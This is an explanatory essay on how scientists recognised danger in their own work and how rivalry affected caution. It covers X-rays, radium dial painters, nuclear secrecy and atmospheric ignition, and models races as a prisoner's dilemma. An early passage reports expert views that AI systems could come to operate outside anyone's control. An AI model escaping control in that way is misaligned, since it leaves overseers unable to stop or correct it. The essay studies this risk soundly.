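# How scientists recognise danger in their own work, and what competition does to their caution

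## What counts as recognising a hazard, and what makes a race

Scientists have repeatedly worked with things that could kill them, or kill many other people, while rivals worked on the same things. X-rays and radium came first, in the 1890s. Nuclear weapons followed, then recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists combine from different organisms), engineered viruses and, most recently, the AI systems that a handful of companies compete to build. People still disagree about whether these scientists knew how dangerous their work was, and whether competition made them less careful, as many assume.

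Loose wording makes it harder to settle what counts as recognising a hazard and what counts as a race. "Knew the risks" may mean that a chemist had read about an accident in another city, that she thought her own bench might kill her, or that she had put up a lead screen. Two groups described as "racing" may only have been in a hurry.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a substance, an organism, a device or an AI system. Risk combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a guide for people who handle dangerous microbes, illustrates the difference with a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. The vial is a hazard, but it poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives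 the example of water on the floor of a room with a barrier across the entrance. The water is still a hazard, but the risk of someone slipping on it is small because the barrier keeps people out.

The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the United Nations disaster office UNDRR, includes human activities in its definition of a hazard, so a line of research can itself be a hazard.

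People often agree about the hazard but disagree about the risk. Two biologists may both accept that a virus could kill thousands and still disagree about whether it will ever escape the laboratory. The definition of risk also needs to include severity. In everyday speech, risk tends to mean likelihood alone, which is adequate for minor hazards such as wet floors but not for a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people, which has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill ten thousand.

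Harm can come from an accident, in which something behaves in a way nobody intended, or from misuse, in which someone deliberately uses it to do harm. Misuse is the worry behind dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that could also do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described accident and misuse as the prevailing categories for the dangers of AI. Another category is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They class it as a malfunction but distinguish it from ordinary ones, such as a chatbot giving a wrong answer, where the owner can still switch the system off. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance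 2026* (2026) instead lists loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks, separately from misuse and crime. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, with some finding human extinction by this route plausible and others dismissing it.

How a hazard could cause harm matters because it determines which precautions work. Thick walls help against a leak but do nothing about a stranger who reads the published method. Secrecy may keep the method from that stranger, but it also means fewer outsiders can spot a mistake. Neither walls nor secrecy help much against a system that its owners can no longer stop.

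In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first treated the crash as a technical failure of the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to support a "structural" view of risk, which considers the incentives of everyone involved and not just the actions of the last person in the chain. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. The Uber case illustrates this view well but is weaker evidence about rivalry, because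 the engineers' fear of competitors was mixed with fear for their jobs and nobody can now separate the two.

### Three levels of awareness

Awareness of danger has three levels. At the lowest, a researcher knows that the field is dangerous but may never apply that knowledge to their own experiments. At the second, the researcher knows that their own work is dangerous, which is what hazard awareness means in the strict sense. At the highest, the researcher changes what they do, for example by adding a shield, slowing the schedule or deciding not to run an experiment.

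Health psychologists have a finer scale, the Precaution Adoption Process Model. The University of Pennsylvania's *Key Constructs* lists its seven stages, which run from never having heard of a hazard to keeping up a precaution over time. The middle stages are the useful ones for scientists, because they separate people who have heard of a precaution but not considered whether they need it from people who have considered it and decided against it. Both groups go unprotected, so they look alike from outside, but a warning might sway the first group and would probably not sway the second.

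Ice hockey provides an example of people recognising a hazard without acting on it. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling cited a 1969 *Newsweek* report published after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury. One player told the magazine "It's foolish not to wear a helmet", but said he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them. Don Awrey, shaken by seeing Green, reportedly said he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew Awrey did not wear one.

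Awrey's case shows that what people say and what they do can each be misleading evidence when taken alone. Someone who had only interviewed him would have assumed he wore a helmet, while someone who had only watched him play on television might have concluded that he saw no danger. Historians of science face the same problem, and most of the people they study are dead and can't be questioned.

Surveys can reach many people at once, and researchers can repeat them years later. They are best for measuring opinion about a field, because that is what they usually cover. Whether a respondent's own project is dangerous is a different question, and a more awkward one to answer on a form. Results also depend heavily on which outcome respondents are asked about and how the analyst summarises their replies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite median forecasts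 of human extinction from AI that are often around 5%, as well as data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a very large-scale disaster. These figures could be used to portray the field as either calm or terrified, and respondents give up nothing by answering a survey.

Private documents give more direct evidence of hazard awareness. Letters, diaries, minutes and internal test results often concern the writer's own work, and they are often dated. At AI companies, they also contain a good deal that outsiders lack. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and leave much of this undisclosed. The Uber engineers' reasons, too, came out only because investigators looked for them. But papers survive unevenly, and people write memos to protect themselves or to win a budget. Hindsight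 also affects which documents get noticed, since a historian who knows how the story ended is likely to pick out one worried letter and pass over many cheerful ones.

Behaviour is harder to fake than words but easier to misread. People who skip a precaution may not know of the danger, may have judged the risk small, or may see the danger clearly but fear losing. People who take a precaution may only be obeying a rule. According to The Hockey News, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for players who entered the league after 1 June 1979. About 30% of players went without in the 1978–79 season, and ten years later only a handful did. By then, wearing a helmet was no evidence that a player feared injury. The figures also complicate the players' own account of 1969, that they went bareheaded because the others did. About 70% were wearing helmets before any rule required it, so the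 others' example did not keep most players bareheaded permanently.

### A race in numbers

A race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large reward, so each developer gains by moving faster than the others. It becomes a problem for people outside it when it involves a shared hazard, meaning a danger that falls on everyone, rivals included, whichever developer causes it. A developer who neglects precautions against a shared hazard puts everyone at risk, unlike a hockey player without a helmet, who risks mainly his own head.

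Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can work carefully or hastily. If both make the same choice, each expects half the prize. If only one is hasty, it tends to finish first, and the expected split is 80 to 20 in its favour. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and the chance of one is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one is hasty and 35% if both are.

Each developer can expect its share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. Two careful developers expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 each. A hasty developer with a careful rival expects 0.80 × 80 = 64, and the rival expects 0.80 × 20 = 16. Two hasty developers expect 0.65 × 50 = 32.5 each.

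| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 16, B 64 |
| A is hasty | A 64, B 16 | A 32.5, B 32.5 |

If B is careful, A can expect 47.5 from being careful and 64 from being hasty. If B is hasty, A can expect 16 from being careful and 32.5 from being hasty. Haste is better for A by 16.5 either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore choose haste and expect 32.5, although both would prefer the 47.5 they would each get if both were careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 35% instead of 5%.

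Much of the harm from haste falls on somebody else. If both sides are careful and A then turns hasty, the extra 15 points of danger take 7.5 off the value of A's original half of the prize, but the larger share is worth 24 to A. The value of B's share drops from 47.5 to 16, and A bears none of that loss. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality.

Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners in separate cells to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma requires that a player do best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. In the example, these payoffs are 64, 47.5, 32.5 and 16. The players need not be greedy, since a developer who wants the prize only to cure diseases, or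 to keep it out of worse hands, can face the same payoffs.

Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down or stops while its rivals remain free to continue. In the example, if both developers are hasty and A alone becomes careful, the chance of catastrophe falls from 35% to 20%, but A's expected payoff halves and B's nearly doubles. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify one obstacle to this as each firm's possible reasoning that a rival will press ahead.

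A common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competing developers at once, overcomes the obstacle because it changes both developers' choices together. The hockey player who wanted the league to make him wear a helmet was asking for such a rule. Here, a fine of 17 for haste would be enough, if someone reliably collected it. Haste would then bring 47 against a careful rival and 15.5 against a hasty one, slightly less than care in each case. Both developers would choose care, neither would pay the fine, and each would be better off by 15 than without the rule.

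### What the example takes for granted

For there to be a race, the winner has to get much more than the loser. If haste moved the split only to 59–41, a hasty developer with a careful rival would expect 47.2, slightly less than it would get by being careful, and neither developer would have a reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that countries should rush to build AI with general human ability, makes the related objection that the gains from winning may be smaller than the racers suppose. But developers act on the prize they believe in, and they may go on believing in a large one for years.

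The prize must also be large compared with the other harm a catastrophe would do. The example treats catastrophe as no worse than winning nothing, which favours haste, since most people would rather lose a race than die. If each developer values the harm from a catastrophe, beyond the lost prize, at more than 110, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. In formal race models, including those of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, developers similarly shift towards restraint as the danger grows, and under intermediate conditions the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

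A race also depends on haste saving time. If careful work were as quick as hasty work, the split would stay at 50–50 and haste would bring 40 while care brought 47.5, so nobody would choose haste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that AI development without regard for safety is faster and easier. That seems likely enough in general, but it is an engineering claim that could fail in a particular laboratory, for example if an accident closed it for a year.

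The example also assumes that no one can enforce an agreement. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the dilemma, were interested in games without binding agreements. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Repetition gives players some influence over each other, because each can respond to the other's haste in the next round, but developers who expect a single decisive finish have no next round. Enforcement also depends on what others can see, as Schelling stressed. A referee can see from across the rink that a player isn't wearing a helmet, but a test skipped inside a private laboratory is harder to detect.

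The example also assumes, less obviously, that both developers know the odds of catastrophe. Suppose neither believes in the catastrophe. Each then expects 50 if they make the same choice, and if they differ, the hasty one expects 80 and the cautious one 20. Both still choose haste, but they see no dilemma and no use for a common rule. An observer who watched only their conduct could not tell them from two developers who knew the odds.

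There are three separate questions to settle about each episode. Did the researchers know that their own work was dangerous, and if so, when did they learn this? When some of them called for caution, what reasons did they give, and how did colleagues and rivals respond? Did the presence of rivals lead people to drop or delay precautions they would otherwise have taken?

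## X-rays and radium, 1895 to 1941

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months they were injuring people who experimented with them. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes the first cases. One experimenter gave himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes, and two months after that someone reported painfully reddened skin. Another man, who exposed his abdomen for two hours a day, developed pain and diarrhoea. He had good evidence that the X-rays were the cause, because both symptoms went away during a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed his experiments, and stopped once he covered himself with lead.

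Late in 1896 the American physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately burned himself with X-rays. According to a chronology from AAOMR, the American academy of dental radiologists, he held a finger of his left hand in an X-ray beam for half an hour a day over several days and recorded the redness, swelling and pain that followed. Lambert, in *Radiation*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, calls the experiment absurd, but Thomson drew the right lesson from it and told others to avoid overexposure, "or there may be cause for regret when too late". By the end of 1897 there were 69 reported cases of skin damage.

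### Why competent people doubted

Most doctors who used X-rays nevertheless spent the rest of the decade blaming the burns on something else, usually electricity. An X-ray tube was a glass bulb with the air pumped out, which the operator ran at high voltage, often within inches of the patient. Serwer explains in *The Rise of Radiation Protection* (1976) that the electrical theory fitted what doctors saw in their clinics. Sparks sometimes jumped from the tube to the skin. Moving the tube further away prevented injuries, as one would expect if a short-range static charge caused them. A grounded sheet of aluminium seemed to help too. Other people blamed ultraviolet light or particles of platinum from the tube, and the inventor Nikola Tesla suspected ozone.

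William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also trained in medicine, was one of the doubters. In *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, a letter of May 1898, he declared it well established that X-rays "cannot burn". His evidence was that he had burned his own hand with a tube whose vacuum was too high for it to give off any X-rays. This proved only that electricity could burn, not that X-rays couldn't. Rollins took injuries seriously and wanted patients to sue any operator who burned them, but his mistake about the cause led him to recommend the wrong shield.

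That year Stover, a Denver doctor, complained in *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* that newspaper stories about burns were hampering surgeons, and offered himself as proof that X-rays were safe. He had stood about thirty times, for fifteen minutes each time, with his chest a couple of inches from the tube while colleagues watched his heart beat. He felt no ill effects, which he credited to using a static machine instead of the more common induction coil.

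Robert Kienböck, a young doctor in Vienna, settled the question in 1900 after an accident with his equipment. While he was treating six patients, his tube punctured and he had to switch to a "softer" one, which gave off more X-rays but had less static charge around it. All six quickly developed skin reactions. The two theories predicted opposite results, so Kienböck tested them directly. He exposed one side of an animal to a soft tube and the other to a hard one, and the side facing the soft tube reacted first. Lead cast a protective shadow that lined up with the exact point where the rays originated, while rubber, a good electrical insulator, gave no protection. He could also explain the older observations. Aluminium helped a little because it absorbed some of the rays. Static machines drove less current through the tube and so produced fewer rays, which is probably how Stover's machine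 had protected him, though he gave a different reason.

Experimenters had obtained similar results by 1898, by covering part of a finger with lead and part with grounded aluminium. Serwer reports that these results had little effect, because doctors trusted thousands of clinical cases over experiments on one or two fingers. Doctors also presumed that X-rays were harmless, and expected anyone who blamed the rays to rule out every other cause first. Rollins did change his mind, and in February 1901 he published "X-Light Can Kill Animals", on an experiment with guinea pigs, in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*. The same volume carried an article by another author entitled "No practical danger from the x-ray". Doll credits Rollins with confirming Kienböck's result. Lambert counts more than 200 papers in which Rollins then urged doctors to use as little exposure as possible, though many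 doctors ignored him.

Part of the trouble was that nobody knew how much radiation was too much. There was no agreed unit until 1928, and before Kienböck, doctors did not think in terms of dose. They assumed that some patients were more sensitive than others, and exposed each one until the skin began to redden. Severe harm also took time to appear, while the benefits were immediate. By early 1901 one American hospital had taken 8,000 diagnostic X-rays, and a survey in 1902 put injuries at one case in 5,000. That figure was reassuring for patients, who might be X-rayed once or twice, but it was little guide to the risk for operators, who worked with the tube every day and often tested its strength by looking at the bones of their own hands on a fluorescent screen.

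### When caution became worth the trouble

Many operators knew their work was hurting them. Serwer argues that lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the neglect, because X-ray treatment depended on the rays' power to damage tissue and many practitioners had red, scaling hands with open sores. They considered these injuries a minor sacrifice. They were aware of the hazard but badly underestimated how severe the harm could be.

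Late in 1902, doctors learned that the damaged skin of Clarence Dally, Edison's assistant, had turned cancerous. Surgeons amputated repeatedly to stop the cancer spreading up his arm, but he died in 1904, aged 39. Edison had cautioned against excessive exposure to X-rays as early as 1896. Yet he kept experimenting with them until about 1901, when he nearly lost his sight, according to an August 1903 newspaper interview with him quoted by the Martinos Center, a medical imaging centre in Boston. He added that he was afraid of radium too.

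Court cases did as much as cancer to make doctors careful with X-rays. In 1902 a German court convicted a doctor of negligent bodily injury, and a patient then sued him for 36,000 marks. Soon afterwards Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, who edited Germany's leading X-ray journal, published rules that required lead around the tube, banned testing with the hand, and limited exposures to under four minutes at 30 centimetres, at most three times a day. He wrote that he wanted to protect doctors from lawsuits as well as patients from burns. Some colleagues found the rules too strict. Albers-Schönberg's own skin was already damaged when he published them, and he died of his X-ray injuries in 1921.

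The German X-ray society's memorial to people killed by work with X-rays and radium bore 169 names in 1936, and a supplement brought the total to 360. Doll dislikes the word "martyrs" for them, because they did not know beforehand what might happen. His objection is fair for the operators of 1896 but harder to maintain for those who carried on after 1902. Herzig's *In the Name of Science* (2001) describes how American accounts of the injuries dwelt on experimenters' willing sacrifice. Admiration for the injured would have made it harder to persuade operators to use lead screens.

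Commercial interest played some part. Specialists bought X-ray equipment to gain an edge over general practitioners, and when the press reported X-ray burns in 1897 and 1898, the profession ran surveys that reassured the public. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, a warning from one dentist to others, Eller (1920) recalls the sellers of his machine assuring him "over and over again" that he needed no separate lead screen. In May 1918 his fingers broke out in a rash. The German X-ray society had issued protection rules in 1913 and its British counterpart in 1915, so by then the trade had little excuse for not knowing the danger, though the individual salesmen may have believed what they told him.

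There is little evidence that rivalry itself made operators careless. Competition was common, but an operator who worked without a shield endangered himself and his patients, not his competitors. Serwer even finds that national rivalries helped bring about international cooperation on protection in the 1920s.

### The dial painters

Radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, had a similar start. Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, the discoverer of radioactivity, both burned their skin by carrying samples in their pockets. Pierre Curie and two physicians showed that radon, the gas radium gives off, could kill mice and hamsters, but no call for precautions followed. Marie Curie treated her damaged hands as a badge of honour, according to Serwer, and her laboratory did not encourage protection.

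The worst injuries came from radium paint. Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor who had studied radioactivity with the Curies, mixed radium with zinc sulphide to make a paint that glowed in the dark, and in 1914 he co-founded a company in Orange, New Jersey, to sell it. The company became the U.S. Radium Corporation in 1921. At its busiest it employed up to 250 young women to paint watch dials and instruments. They sharpened their brushes between their lips. Sharpe's *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters* cites an insurance statistician's estimate that a woman who painted 250 dials a day, licking her brush fourteen times per dial, swallowed about 1.75 grams of paint. The women were paid by the piece, so they earned more if they painted faster. Painters elsewhere mostly used an oil or varnish paint, applied with glass rods or metal nibs.

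Some employees knew far more about radium than the painters did. Elizabeth Hughes joined in 1920 from the U.S. Bureau of Standards, which measured most of the radium sold in America. She later testified that the Bureau had instructed her on the dangers from the start, according to Coursey's *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (2022). Her chief there had burned his hands. The Bureau's staff handled radium with forceps, worked behind lead screens and had regular blood tests. Anyone whose blood showed damage got leave or other work. In Orange, supervisors told girls as young as 15 that the paint was safe and might even improve their looks.

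The company's chemists were exposed to radium too, not only the painters who licked their brushes. The evidence for lead screens and forceps comes from the Bureau, not the company. At the company, von Sochocky was so contaminated that he had to correct his instrument readings for the radiation from his own body. Contamination had also made the extraction plant useless for measuring small samples, so Hughes did her measurements in a laboratory 1.2 kilometres away.

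The experts also knew too little about the effects of swallowing radium. They knew that a strong source outside the body could burn skin and damage blood, but many thought small amounts were harmless or even healthy to swallow. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, drank radium himself to see how fast his body would get rid of it. Few experts had considered that radium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores it in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years.

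### The Drinker report

In October 1922 a local doctor reported a painter whose jawbone was dying. State officials looked for phosphorus, a known cause of such injuries, and found none. In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist with the state health department, wrote that he believed radium was to blame. He was right but had no proof, and nobody followed it up. Seven painters died between 1922 and 1924, and doctors recorded causes of death that included syphilis and mouth ulcers.

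Arthur Roeder, the company's president, then invited Cecil Drinker of Harvard, an expert on industrial health, to investigate. Drinker visited in April 1924 with two Harvard colleagues, his wife Katherine and William Castle. Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013) reports that they found radioactive dust throughout the factory, no protection against it, and women who glowed down to their corsets. Cecil Drinker told Roeder that radium was making the women ill and urged him to take precautions. Roeder blamed an infection from outside the factory. When he heard that Drinker meant to publish, he threatened to sue, and Drinker backed down.

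Meanwhile New Jersey's labour department had received an altered version of the report, in which "every girl is in perfect condition". Alice Hamilton, another Harvard colleague, found this out and wrote to Katherine Drinker in April 1925. In her letter, as given in Environmental History's *Radium girls*, she added that Roeder was telling everyone the report cleared him of responsibility. The Drinkers published the real report that August despite the threat. New Jersey's labour commissioner ordered the company to adopt all their recommendations, and the factory closed.

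Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, supplied the physical proof. On 5 June 1925 the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, died of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells. Martland found radioactive material in Leman's organs. He then examined living painters by placing an electroscope, which detects radiation, 18 inches above their chests and by testing their breath for radon. By October he had described radium poisoning as a new occupational disease. Von Sochocky helped with the measurements and discovered that his own breath was more radioactive than the painters'. He died of aplastic anaemia in November 1928.

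The company kept contesting the diagnosis. Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University scientist and its paid consultant, wrote in December 1926 that "an industrial hazard does not exist in the painting of luminous dials". He conceded in 1928 that Martland had been right. But that April he, Schlundt and the company's chief physicist tested five women who were suing, and reported no radium in any of them. The testers had held the electroscope two or three feet away, where the signal is weaker. Hughes, now working for the women's lawyer, had each woman breathe on a zinc sulphide screen, which sparkled all five times. In June the company settled without admitting liability, giving each woman $10,000 and a yearly pension of $600.

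Sharpe maintains that neither the company nor the doctors knew how dangerous swallowed radium was. For the early years this is probably right. Grace Fryer, who led the lawsuit, had left the factory in 1920, two years before the first reported case, and nothing Roeder disclosed in 1924 could have removed the radium from her bones. His conduct mattered for the women still painting in 1924 and 1925, and for the sick ones whose doctors were guessing. Ignorance cannot explain the doctored report, though it does explain how lip-pointing began. Nor was the ignorance entirely innocent, since another radium producer, the Standard Chemical Company, promoted radium as a medicine in its own magazine. The producers competed with one another, but neither Sharpe nor Coursey attributes lip-pointing to that competition. Fear of lawsuits and lost business was enough to make Roeder hide a danger, even without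 a race against rivals.

### The first limits

Early limits on exposure were based on what people could see. Rollins left a photographic plate outside the tube's shielding for seven minutes and considered the shielding adequate if the plate did not fog. In the 1920s the usual measure was the skin erythema dose, the amount of radiation that turns skin red. Arthur Mutscheller, an American physicist, estimated that staff in well-shielded X-ray rooms received about a tenth of that dose each month. They looked healthy, so he divided that figure by ten for safety and in 1924 proposed a "tolerance dose" of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month. Lambert puts this at very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers.

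Once a unit was agreed, committees could set numerical limits. In 1934 an American committee chose 0.1 roentgen a day, about half of Mutscheller's figure, and Doll gives the international limit of that year as about 1 rad a week, or some 500 millisieverts a year. All of these limits were based on the assumption that radiation did no harm below some threshold. None rested on a long follow-up of workers, and because cancers can take decades to appear, the good health of staff in 1924 was weak evidence of safety. Martland suggested in 1931 that there might be no safe threshold for cancer, but standard-setters did not abandon the assumption of a threshold until after the Second World War.

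Lauriston Taylor, who chaired the American X-ray committee, wrote that practical needs usually determine radiation standards, which are always a compromise between using radiation and eliminating it (Taylor, 1980).

The limit for radium inside the body rested on better evidence, which came from the painters. Ending lip-pointing had reduced the danger but not removed it. Government investigators found up to 11.3 micrograms of radium in people who had started work before 1927, and up to 3.5 in those who started later. The physicist Robley Evans studied 27 people with radium in their bodies and saw injuries only in those who retained about 1 microgram or more. Mollie Maggia, the first painter known to have died, had 48.4 micrograms in her body when doctors exhumed it in 1927. In 1941 a committee that included Evans, Martland, Flinn and representatives of the radium industry took Evans's figure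 of 1 microgram, again divided by ten, and set the limit at 0.1 microgram.

According to Coursey, the nine men on the committee asked themselves how much radium they would accept in the bodies of their own wives and daughters, but left this reasoning out of the published handbook. Three years later, scientists on the atomic bomb project used the committee's radium limit to work out the first limit for plutonium.

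## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1954

In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron strikes it. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and might start a chain reaction. Physicists argued that year about whether to make public that a bomb might be possible.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. He predicted that many people would consider action premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable,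 and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted the patent for money.

### Szilard's request

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. They had not agreed. When Szilard put the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's reasoning was much like that of the doctors who presumed X-rays harmless until someone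 proved otherwise.

Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission but said nothing about secrecy. No cable followed, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and his friends tried again that month, after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The Columbia physicists had found the same neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back their papers because most of the group wanted to. On 31 March, Szilard's group telegraphed the French to ask them to do the same. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish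 physicist, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results secret, but he went along with the plan.

Joliot's group refused, for several reasons that Weart identified. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His group thought a bomb was much further off than nuclear power, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for developing nuclear power. They could scarcely believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they had seen an American news release which wrongly implied that a Washington laboratory had already announced their result. Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late".

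The American government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, blamed the French for the pact's failure. It reported that leading American and British physicists had agreed to withhold publication and Joliot had refused. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* gives much the same explanation. This is a little hard on Joliot, because Fermi's letter had told him that he had competition, and nobody with Fermi's standing had written to support the pact. The Americans also feared losing out. Eugene Wigner, one of Szilard's allies, told a British colleague that they knew their interests might suffer if others published while they held back. Unless a group trusted all the others to hold back, it was being asked to do so alone.

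On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, three scientists sent two separate letters to the authorities, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government.

### The censorship of 1940

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their papers, because they were giving up a chance to make their names.

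That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 plan drop, had since changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep it secret. In late May, Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

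The *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a letter on 15 June describing the first step of that process. Its authors had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who sat on a National Research Council committee, was already writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest privately, and expected to publish those eventually with their original dates and a note of thanks. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit as German troops were pursuing the defeated French army that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

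The graphite result is the best evidence that secrecy achieved something. German physicists measured carbon's absorption later in 1940, got a figure that was much too high, and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But a German bomb needed more than a good moderator, and nobody can know how quickly the Germans would have used Fermi's number. Secrecy also kept the result from British scientists, who went on thinking carbon an unlikely choice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, took their absence as a clue, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

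### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist who had supported Szilard, raised a different danger at a meeting in Berkeley. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. This would release more energy, which would heat the surrounding air and perhaps spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also considered the hydrogen in the oceans. They decided the question needed further experiments.

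Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the project tested its first bomb, at the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes physicists as already knowing that ignition was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke's view that nobody could rule it out without measurements seems nearer the truth. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for the comparison. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash at Trinity last longer than he expected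 and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the full argument in August 1946, in a secret report numbered LA-602. A fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The three men therefore worked out a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

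Above 1, the reaction dies out. Below 1, it can spread.

To estimate how much energy fusion in the air would produce, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concentrates on nitrogen, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The paper assumes that every reaction releases this much. The reaction rate also depends on the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. With no measurement available, the paper uses the physical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if every collision caused a reaction. One version of the calculation keeps this figure even for slow nuclei, which seldom get close enough to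 fuse because their electric charges repel each other.

Energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

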